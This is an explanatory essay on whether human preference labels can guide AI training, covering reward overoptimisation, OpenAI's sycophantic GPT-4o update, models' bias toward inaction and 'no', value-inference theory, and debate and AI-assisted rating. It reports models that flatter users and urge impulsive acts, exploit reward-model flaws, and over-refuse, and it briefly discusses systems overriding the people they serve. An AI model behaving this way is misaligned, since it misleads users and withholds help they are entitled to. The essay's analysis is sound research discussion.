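Too much optimisation can also make a model worse while its scores keep rising, because the highest-scoring answers include many that the reward model overrates. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work showing that related problems arise even in methods that train directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Bias can grow in other kinds of models too. They cite a finding that image classifiers can link certain activities with one gender more strongly than their training pictures did.

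### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

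A small change in the balance of signals can determine whether training makes a model more or less agreeable. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.3 points lower than a blunt one on the primary signal and 0.6 points higher on users' ratings. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the agreeable answer scores 0.12 points lower overall (0.8 × −0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6), and training makes the model less agreeable. If the primary signal's weight drops to 60 per cent, the agreeable answer scores 0.06 points higher, and training makes the model more agreeable, even though the raters' and users' judgements haven't changed.

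A paid rater usually compares two answers to somebody else's question and has nothing at stake. A ChatGPT user instead rates an answer to her own question, perhaps about her business plan, and may enjoy hearing that she is right. Her rating therefore fails Rawls's condition that the judge should not stand to gain from the answer. She also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect that arrangement to be the worst.

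So the episode is not evidence that paid labels made GPT-4o sycophantic. If OpenAI is right, its primary signal was limiting sycophancy, but the company does not explain how much of that signal came from human raters. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

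OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it either. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It measured that response partly by thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a user's liking for flattery would have counted in the update's favour in both training and testing. The expert testers were also relying on human judgement, but they were experienced and had spent a long time with the model.

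OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would bring the ratings closer to considered judgements, since a user who has had time to act on bad advice knows more than she did when she read it. But someone who never discovers that the advice was bad may stay satisfied for years.

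### Biases in moral advice

Training may also produce errors that the raters would not make. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four language models. The researchers began with 285 Americans and gave people and models the same 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). In the dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

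The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, suppose you are on an important call when your roommate needs help. Answering "no" when asked whether you would leave the call to help means you would stay, and answering "no" when asked whether you would stay on the call means you would leave, so giving both answers is a contradiction.

The researchers tested this with everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked about an act in one version of each dilemma and about not doing it in the other. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

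The models' preference for inaction could be mistaken for altruism. When the altruistic choice required action, such as quitting a job, the models made it about half the time. When it required doing nothing, they made it 99.25 per cent of the time on average. People made the altruistic choice about half the time in both cases. A developer who tested the models only on questions where the altruistic choice was to do nothing would conclude that they were far more altruistic than people.

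To find the cause, the researchers compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The first had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers had fine-tuned (further trained) the second as a chatbot and the third on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had the two biases. Maier told Dolan that efforts to make the model match the company's and its users' views of how a chatbot should behave had "induced the biases documented in our paper".

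The paper itself reports only some evidence that fine-tuning is the cause. The comparison covered only one family of models, and turning a pretrained model into a chatbot takes several steps. Developers show it examples of good answers, teach it to refuse dangerous requests and train it on preferences. Any of these steps could have made it more likely to say no, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

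If preference labels are responsible for the model's habit of saying no, it may be because raters preferred cautious answers. The raters probably did not pass on a habit of their own, since people hardly have one. Caution is often sensible when a user asks for help with something dangerous, and it often means refusing. A reward model could then have learned to favour "no" in general, and the language model could have carried that over to questions about roommates. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain how people with fairly consistent moral judgements could train a model to make inconsistent ones.

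Huang (2026) argues in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that the bias comes from the order and wording of the answers, not from a change in the model's moral judgement. If so, the yes–no results are poor evidence that training distorts a model's values. Getting opposite advice after rephrasing a question is still a problem for the user, though, and explaining the yes–no bias doesn't by itself explain the preference for inaction. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe the models people use now.

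### Could the biases come from pretraining?

A language model is trained on human writing before any rater sees its answers. The people in that writing flatter their employers, defer to their friends' opinions and advise one another to leave things alone. So a model might acquire its biases from the text, and fine-tuning might only make them easier to see.

Researchers tested this explanation by taking models with different patterns of bias and training each on the other's fine-tuning data. If the biases came from fine-tuning, they should have moved with the data. Across 32 cognitive biases, pretraining was the main cause, while the fine-tuning data and chance variation between training runs modified biases that were already there.

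This seems to contradict the Llama comparison, in which the pretrained model had neither moral bias. But the two experiments looked at different biases, and the first swapped sets of instructions and model answers, not preference labels, so it doesn't show how much optimisation against a reward model adds. A pretrained model might also have a tendency that appears only after developers train it to answer as an adviser.

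Under the formula for the odds, both explanations of sycophancy can be partly right. Pretraining and any early fine-tuning determine the starting odds, and the labels determine the factor by which training multiplies those odds. In the example, a model that begins with 20 per cent agreeable answers reaches 65 per cent, but one that begins with 5 per cent reaches only 29 per cent with the same labels and optimisation.

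Removing the raters' bias would therefore not remove a bias the model already had. If raters split evenly between agreement and correction, the score difference is zero, and the model keeps agreeing 20 per cent of the time however hard the developers optimise. Training reduces a habit that came from the pretraining text only if raters prefer the correction, which requires them to notice the mistake.

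## Can a learner infer people's values by modelling their errors?

A developer who thinks that her labels contain errors could keep the labels and correct for the errors. In the earlier example, a confident tone added 1.5 points to the inaccurate medical answer's score and put it half a point ahead. If she knows the size of this effect, she can subtract it, and the accurate answer will lead by 1 point. But the labels show only the half-point lead, and they would look the same if tone had no effect and the raters valued the inaccurate answer more.

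### The same behaviour fits different values

A man bets on a fair coin, but only after a losing streak. He stakes 1 each time and wins 0.9 if the coin lands his way. He may value money and believe, by the gambler's fallacy, that his chance of winning has risen to 0.6, so that he expects to gain 0.14 per bet (0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 1). Or he may know that the chance is 0.5 and expect to lose 0.05 per bet (0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1), but think the excitement is worth the loss. A system that wants to help him should talk him out of the bets if the first explanation is right, and leave him alone if the second is.

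Watching him longer may not help. Suppose the casino varies what it pays for a win. If he believes his chance of winning is 0.6, he will bet whenever a win pays more than two thirds of his stake. If he knows the coin is fair but gets excitement worth a sixth of his stake from each bet, he will bet in exactly the same cases. We could ask him, but we can use his answer to tell which explanation is right only if we assume he is honest and understands his own motives.

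Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They divide any explanation of behaviour into two parts. A *reward function* scores outcomes by how much the person values them, and a *planner*, which contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs, turns those values into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can be defined to output the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

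The result holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more data will not solve the problem. A system also cannot find a safe compromise between the possible reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss.

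### Why simpler explanations don't help

When two theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. A planner that ignores a person's values looks contrived, so we might expect this preference to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider explanations like these:

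- The man values nothing, and bets after losing streaks by reflex.
- He values betting after losing streaks and not betting at other times, and he is perfectly rational.
- He hates doing exactly that, and always does what he hates most.

A programmer who already has a description of the man's behaviour can produce any of these three explanations by adding a few lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the description, because running the explanation produces the behaviour. So these three are among the simplest explanations, though none would be useful to someone who wanted to help him.

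The sensible explanations also have opposites that are about as simple, because reversing an explanation adds almost nothing to the program. Instead of saying that the man wants money and tries to get it, we can say that he wants to lose money and does the opposite of what he wants.

We can see the same thing in the formula for preference labels. Engineers often write it with a rationality parameter, β, which says how closely a rater's choices follow her real preferences:

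P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

The Bradley-Terry formula used so far sets β to 1. If β is 0, raters choose at random, and if β is very large, they almost always choose the output they value more. When 73 per cent of raters choose A, the labels fit a β of 1 with A better by 1 point and a β of −1 with B better by 1 point equally well. Engineers exclude the second by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what they value. Few people would dispute this assumption, but the labels don't show that it is true.

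These proofs hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could invent one in which a favoured explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the trivial ones. They argue that it would have to include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That is plausible, and even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

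Looking inside the person's head might help, as they illustrate with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is playing as though his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better cards. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to know what the program's variables stood for, and it is much harder to know what the parts of a brain stand for.

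People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions about what others value and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. The two researchers call these *normative assumptions* and think a learner will need some too. They mention reflective equilibrium as one proposal for working out what a person values, but consider all such proposals so far "underdefined and disputed".

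A learner that corrects for people's errors goes beyond their judgements. But it first needs an assumption about what counts as an error, and that assumption also comes from human judgement.

### Assuming a bias or learning it

The most direct approach is to assume that people have a particular bias. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and *hyperbolic discounting*. Someone who discounts hyperbolically gives too much weight to whatever is immediate. In a common version, a reward worth V that arrives in D days feels worth V / (1 + D) now.

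Suppose a woman books an exercise class on Sunday for the following Friday, then cancels on Friday morning to stay in bed. Staying in bed gives her a benefit worth 4 immediately, and the class gives her one worth 7 a day later. On Sunday, five days ahead, the class feels better (7/7 = 1, against 4/6 = 0.67). On Friday morning, bed feels better (4, against 7/2 = 3.5). A learner that attributes the inconsistency to random error infers from one choice each way that she values the two about equally, while a learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting can infer that she values the class more.

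That seems right if she regrets cancelling. But perhaps she didn't know on Sunday how tired she would be on Friday. If we assume that she discounts hyperbolically, we favour Sunday's choice, and we can't tell from her choices alone whether we should.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, without specifying the biases in advance. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Their method improved very little on assuming random error, which the team blamed on the weaknesses of the neural network they used. The impossibility result suggests that even a better network would need some assumption to tell a bias from an unusual preference.

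A researcher can supply such an assumption by setting the goal herself. She could give the bettor somebody else's money and pay him according to how much he wins. If he still bets after losing streaks, she has some evidence that he misjudges the odds, which she can use to interpret the bets he makes with his own money. She has to assume that he follows her instructions, that he isn't still betting for fun, and that he thinks about the odds the same way at the casino.

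A learner also needs to model raters' false beliefs about the system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes a formula in which a label depends on what the rater thinks an agent will be able to do after training. In simulations, agents usually performed best when raters' beliefs were close to the most accurate ones. They often performed worse when raters assumed that the agent would act perfectly.

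### Errors can reveal what people value

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about her values than a perfectly rational one, if the learner has the right model of her errors.

Inferring values from preference labels already relies on a simple model of errors. Someone who always picks the output she values more will choose A every time, whether she prefers it slightly or greatly. But if she sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when the difference matters more to her, we can infer the size of the difference from how often she chooses A, which is how 73 per cent was converted to 1 point.

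Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers merging into traffic, each with one of four possible sets of preferences. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake, so her driving reveals what she wants. The learner typically gave the true preferences a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than chance, when the drivers planned seven steps ahead, and about 50 per cent when they planned only three.

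The researchers tested eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated problems. Seven of them made values easier to infer than perfect rationality did, at some level of severity and with enough data. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

All this requires the learner to assume the right kind of bias. When a simulated person had a bias but the learner assumed that she made only random errors, it could do worse than if it had kept its initial guess. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she has not thought about a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she considered both will infer that she values the small one almost as much as the large one, or more. In the simulations, the learner often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

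Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody has an independent record of what a real person values, so they could not have checked their results with real people. If they had asked people about their values, they would have had to make assumptions about errors in the answers, with no way to find out whether those assumptions were wrong. Real people also have many biases at once, some of which psychologists may not have discovered yet.

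### How accurate must the model be?

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives only slightly wrong values. It does in the example of the confident answer, where a developer who subtracts 1.2 points for tone when the true figure is 1.5 concludes that the accurate answer is better by 0.7 points instead of 1. But when two options are close, a small error can reverse their order. If the accurate answer were really better by only 0.2 points, the same mistake would put the inaccurate answer ahead by 0.1.

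Hong and colleagues studied learners that infer a person's values by watching them act. They first proved that an arbitrarily small error in the learner's model of the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred values. But their proof uses a bias constructed to cause that large error by distorting exactly the actions the learner happens to observe. Real biases are unlikely to match the observed actions so closely.

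Hong and colleagues then proved a more hopeful result. Under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred values is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model, so halving the model's error halves this upper limit. The main condition is roughly that as someone comes to value an outcome more, an action that has become less likely does not become more likely again. For example, if you prefer chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate more should never make you choose vanilla. Many natural biases seem to meet this condition, but the paper gives a simple navigation problem where it fails.

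The researchers also tested ten real people in a game where the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer from their flying where the landing pad was. The more closely its model matched how they flew, the more accurately it located the pad, and small errors in the model never led to large errors in its estimate of the pad's location. The researchers could measure the learner's accuracy because they had placed the pad themselves.

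Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less hopeful. They object that Hong and colleagues compare values by how close the numbers are, which can be misleading. If one learner gives A 0.01 points and B none, and another does the reverse, their numbers are almost identical but they disagree about whether A or B is better. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all the ways a person could act. They prove that, by this measure, no standard model of behaviour can guarantee a good answer if it is even slightly wrong about how people act.

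One of their theorems concerns how much people discount the future. Suppose a person treats 10 points tomorrow as worth 9 points today, but the learner assumes 9.1. By the learner's calculation, gaining 9.1 points today and losing 10 tomorrow cancel out for her, as do gaining 9,100 today and losing 10,000 tomorrow. The learner could therefore attribute to her a reward function that contains huge gains and losses of this kind without changing its predictions of her behaviour. But at her actual discount rate, the larger pair is worth 100 points (9,100 − 9,000), which could easily outweigh everything she really cares about. This can happen however small the error about discounting is, because larger gains and losses can always make up for a smaller error.

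These are worst cases. The theorem shows only that the learner could settle on such a reward function, and a developer could exclude very large rewards in advance if she were confident that people's real values did not include them. The result about discounting also matters less when a rater compares two finished answers than when a learner watches someone act over time. Skalse and Abate have shown that nobody can guarantee good results in general, but Hong and colleagues give some evidence that results are often good in practice. A developer who relies on that evidence would still want a way to notice when her own case is an exception.

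*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a learner that assumes perfect choices cannot tolerate any error in that assumption, but one that allows for random slips can tolerate many kinds of error in its assumptions. In particular, getting β wrong by the same factor for everyone does not change the ranking. If 73 per cent of raters choose A and the developer sets β to 0.5 instead of 1, she will infer a difference of 2 points instead of 1, but A still comes first. She may then need to reduce the optimisation strength, λ, because doubling every score difference has the same effect on training as doubling λ.

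For the same reason, no single positive value of β can correct a systematic error. If 62 per cent of raters choose the inaccurate answer because of its tone, the learner will rank it first whatever β is. To change the ranking, the developer has to treat some labels differently from others.

### Giving less weight to suspect labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every label its own β. For each label, an AI judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is then:

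β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which made the drop abrupt. A label with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.998, and one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002.

During training, a label with a low β has little effect on the scores. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, and the judge gives the biased choices a D of 0.6 and the correct one 0.2. At the start of training, the three biased labels together have less than a hundredth of the effect on the scores that the single correct label has. Unlike the agreement penalty, which changes an answer's score, this method changes how much the reward model learns from each label.

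Horter and colleagues tested it on two collections of questions designed to bring out cognitive biases. The smaller has 205 questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the neglect of regression to the mean. The larger has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to a choice between the correct answer and the answer someone with the bias would give. They then created the labels themselves, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

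Before this training, the language model chose the correct answer to 42.4 per cent of the test questions in the larger collection. After training with the same β for every label, that figure fell to less than 2 per cent. Three in four labels had favoured the biased answer, and optimisation made the model choose it almost every time. With β adjusted for each label, the figure was 67.6 per cent, so the model ended up less biased than it began even though most of its labels were wrong. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

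The method worked less well as the share of biased labels rose, but it continued to help:

| Share of labels favouring the biased answer | Correct after training with β fixed at 1 | Correct after training with β adjusted for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the smaller collection, 49.2 per cent of the adjusted model's answers were correct, compared with 9 to 10 per cent for a fixed β. The adjusted model also scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, that difference could be due to chance.

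Assessing the rater's choice, and not just the question, was an important part of the judge's role. When the researchers used only an estimate of how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the model did no better than with a fixed β. That version gives little weight to every label on a question likely to provoke a bias, including the labels the learner most needs, which come from people who avoided the bias.

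The results depended heavily on how well the judge could tell biased answers from correct ones. For the 21 biases where it could do so more than 85 per cent of the time, the method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases where the judge was right less than 55 per cent of the time, the method improved accuracy by 1 point at most. Horter and colleagues point out that even these weak judges did not make performance worse. But training with a fixed β had already left the model with almost no correct answers overall, so there was little room for it to get worse. If the judge can't recognise a bias, the model will probably learn it almost completely.

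A small model released in 2023 judged the larger collection. ChatGPT 5.2, which judged the smaller collection, identified the biased answer 98 per cent of the time. Better judges may therefore fix part of this problem, at least for biases that psychologists have already described.

Horter and colleagues simulated the labels, rather than collecting them from human raters, by setting how often the biased answer would be preferred. Real raters' errors are unlikely to be so regular. A rater might be biased on some questions and careless on others, or have a good reason for a choice that looks like a bias.

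The experiment also used correct answers that did not come from the labels. For the larger collection, the researchers gave the judge 20 examples of each bias with the biased answer marked. If the judge regularly mistook the correct answer for the biased one, they reversed its verdicts for that bias. They also chose k and θ by testing which values best separated correct answers from biased ones. These known answers let them avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which is that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a preference or its opposite is the error.

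Anyone who knows probability theory can mark such examples for the gambler's fallacy. But on a question like Ruth's debt, the judge would only learn to discount labels that disagreed with whoever marked the examples.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let an AI overrule what people say they prefer. They reply that they do this only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That restriction is reasonable for errors about probability. It is less reassuring where psychologists disagree about whether the participants made a mistake, as they do about some answers to the Linda and disease problems.

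Because β never falls below zero, the method can also only ignore errors, whereas Chan and colleagues' learner learned from biased labels. If every rater made the same mistake on a question, the adjusted labels would contain almost no information about the right answer.

### Can a learner stay uncertain?

A system could remain uncertain about a person's values instead of committing to one account of them. In an *assistance game*, a person knows what she values, at least approximately, and a machine tries to serve those values without knowing what they are. It treats everything she says and does as evidence about them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described an early version in 2016. This approach is attractive because an uncertain machine has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people correct it.

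Suppose a system has to decide whether to accept a job offer on a woman's behalf. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the job would make her 10 points better off, and a 40 per cent chance that she values her time at home so much that the job would make her 10 points worse off. If the system accepts without asking her, her expected gain is 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it asks and she always answers correctly, her expected gain is 6 points, because the system accepts only when the job is good for her. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, her expected gain is still 5 points.

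The system's choice depends on its estimate of how often she is wrong. If it estimates that she is wrong half the time, asking her and doing as she says is worth only 1 point, so it will accept the job without consulting her. If she is actually right nine times out of ten, she loses 3 points on average because the system overestimated her error rate.

A system can also go wrong by trusting her answers too much. Suppose the salary dazzles her, and she would say yes whether or not the job suited her. The system asks her on three different days, and she says yes each time. If it assumes that she makes random errors one time in ten, each yes multiplies the odds that the job is good for her by nine. After three answers, its estimate of the probability has risen from 60 to 99.9 per cent, and it has no reason to ask again. The estimate should have stayed at 60 per cent, because she would have given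 the same answers either way. The system started out uncertain and treated her judgements only as evidence, but it still went wrong because it mistook a systematic error for a random one.

Even a system that models someone's errors correctly may treat her in ways she would object to. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued that to serve an irrational person well, a robot should not always obey her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such a robot would take control away from her, which they call the darker side of the argument. They admit that their mathematics leaves out the value people place on deciding for themselves. A designer could add that value, but the system would then have to infer how much it matters to each person, again from behaviour that may contain errors.

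A system may be unsure whether the man who bets after losing streaks is mistaken about the coin or bets for excitement. If both explanations predict the same bets, watching him will never change the probability the system gives each one. Blocking a bet saves him 0.05 of his stake if he is mistaken, but leaves him about 0.117 worse off if he bets for excitement worth a sixth of his stake. The system should therefore block his bets only if it is more than 70 per cent sure that he is mistaken, and whether it is that sure depends on the probabilities its designers gave it at the start.

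## Can better conditions or AI help make human judgements reliable enough?

A learner that corrects raters' labels needs an assumption about which labels are wrong. A developer can instead try to collect better labels by training the raters, helping them reflect or giving them an AI assistant. She then has to show that the new judgements are more accurate than the old ones, which is harder than showing that they are different.

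### Training raters and changing the question

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested small changes of this kind with a computer game. A car loses a point for every move and gains one for every coin and 50 for reaching a marker. People said which of two short paths they preferred.

Suppose the marker is ten moves away and each path takes four moves. On the first path the car collects three coins but gets no closer to the marker, so it scores −1. On the second it drives straight towards the marker and scores −4. Someone who adds up the points on each path will choose the first, but someone who asks which path shows better decisions will choose the second, because if the car then goes straight to the marker, it will finish with 40 points, compared with 39 after the first path.

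A learning algorithm has to assume that people follow one of these rules, and the researchers tried to make people follow the one it assumed. When they replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", people's choices moved slightly towards adding up points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had an even weaker effect, which could be due to chance. Training people to apply one of the rules, and having them practise it with feedback, made their labels fit that rule much more closely. But each trained group had only nine or ten people, and only those who had learned to add up points still showed the effect in a different game. The researchers suspect that the other rule was tiring to apply.

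The algorithm can learn less from labels even when they fit its assumption better. It learned to play the game worse from people trained to add up points than from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in the rule of adding up points, since quite different ways of scoring the game can fit the same labels.

They could detect this problem because they had chosen the scoring and taught it to everyone. They say their method changes only how people express their values, not the values themselves. That is plausible when the scoring sets a coin's value at one point. But a rater who compares two replies to a grieving user may still be forming her preference as she compares them. If a developer trains her to weigh warmth against accuracy in a certain way, she may adopt a view she didn't have before. Her labels will then fit the developer's model of her, and the developer may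 conclude that the model was already right before the training.

### Talking through the reasons

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to find out what people meant by their judgements rather than train them in how to judge. They showed 21 people a simple game in which four figures each own an orchard, and asked whether one of the figures was behaving respectfully.

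Each person first commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed what the person was paying attention to and suggested other things to consider. Seven of the 21 people changed their minds at this point and went back over the examples. Next, the program asked about the example it was least sure of. Finally, a language model read the whole conversation and predicted the person's verdicts on new examples.

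The dialogue method scored 68 per cent, on a measure where guessing scores 50, compared with 59 per cent for a model that had people's comments on examples but no dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas about a self-driving car that must endanger one group or another. The dialogue method scored 65 per cent and the model without dialogue scored 53. The dialogue method needed only four to six examples from each person. With 30 labels from each person, an ordinary neural network reached 79 per cent on the car dilemmas without dialogue, so dialogue seems most useful when labels are scarce.

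The conversations also revealed disagreements that labels alone would not show. People used 12 different features to decide what was respectful, such as whether a figure stayed in its own orchard or picked up litter before taking apples. One person relied on a single feature, and three people used seven. A network trained on everyone's labels together did no better than chance at predicting individual verdicts, because people meant different things by "respectful".

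Raters in Wu's experiment defended choices they had never made, so it is encouraging that people's reasons helped to predict their labels here. But Blair and colleagues measured accuracy against labels people gave after the conversation, and several participants told interviewers that the program's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Suppose the program suggests that picking up litter is respectful, and a participant agrees and labels the examples accordingly. The program will predict her labels well whether it reminded her of something she already cared about or gave her the idea. The comparison model didn't have the conversation, so it would miss the change.

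### More raters and better raters

A developer can also collect several judgements of the same output. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people recruited online to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the five or six people who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6 per cent.

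If each rater had a 75 per cent chance of judging any given sentence correctly, and their mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right roughly 90 per cent of the time. The actual gain was much smaller, probably because many raters went wrong on the same sentences, and voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the raters make.

Practice helped more than voting. In a later round, people from the same pool were right 82.7 per cent of the time on their own, although some weaker raters may have dropped out.

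Jain and colleagues took their correct answers from other raters whom they considered high-quality. That is reasonable for the date of a battle, which anyone can look up, but harder to justify for a moral question. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order of the cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements as much as those of other academics, so hiring philosophers to label moral questions would cost a developer more without removing this error.

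Group discussion might succeed where voting fails. If one rater in five finds a document that proves a sentence false, she will lose a vote by four to one, but in a discussion she can show the others the document. However, discussion makes people's mistakes less independent. If everyone defers to the first speaker, the group will be right only as often as that person is. Blair and colleagues cite research on deliberative polling, in which citizens discuss an issue before giving their opinions, as evidence that reflection makes preferences better defined. But a preference can be well defined and still mistaken, like that of the gambler who is clear about when he wants to bet because he believes that fate rewards patience.

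### AI critiques and debates

Some outputs are too long or too technical for even a practised rater to check. An AI assistant could point out their flaws, or two AI systems could argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the second method, called debate, in 2018. A rater might miss a statistic that a single AI invented, but in a debate the opposing AI can win by exposing it, and the judge only has to follow the exchange. Debate therefore depends on true claims being easier to defend to a human judge than false ones.

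Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People who did well may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy helps only while people know something the model doesn't. According to Jain and colleagues, debate has helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

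Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its answer was right for three of the four questions. People were right 55 per cent of the time before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards. If they had accepted its answer every time, they would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

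Half of them had first read a model's arguments for both answers. They were 73 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. They were more accurate than the others when the model's answer was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication. But the probabilities they gave for their final answers were less accurate overall.

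In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they noticed the model's contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Online research did not reliably protect people from the model's mistakes either. In a second study, people who checked an AI's answers online became more confident even in wrong answers.

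Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of AI help. They built an AI fact-checker that was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences, well above the human raters, but only 60.5 per cent of the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. Raters did better than the AI on those 280, and the researchers tested whether it could still help them. Some of the results were:

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
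|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations from sources | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear difference from no help) |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| Two opposing AI reports, as in a one-round debate | No clear difference from no help | No clear difference from no help |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow it, even though the researchers had warned them that the AI might be wrong. Those who saw only the sources benefited less when the AI was right but did no worse when it was wrong. The opposing reports neither helped nor hurt, and the raters may have ignored them.

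The best system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of raters with access to the sources. It judged 91.3 per cent of all the sentences correctly, compared with 89.3 per cent when the raters had no help. But once the raters had more practice, the sources no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate overall. A company that tested its assistant only on new raters could therefore fail to notice that it makes experienced raters less accurate.

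*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. On 122 items where an AI had low confidence, one form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people adopted its answer more than half the time. Their accuracy on those items was no lower than without help, so the help may have failed to correct mistakes that many of them would have made anyway.

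### Written principles instead of labels

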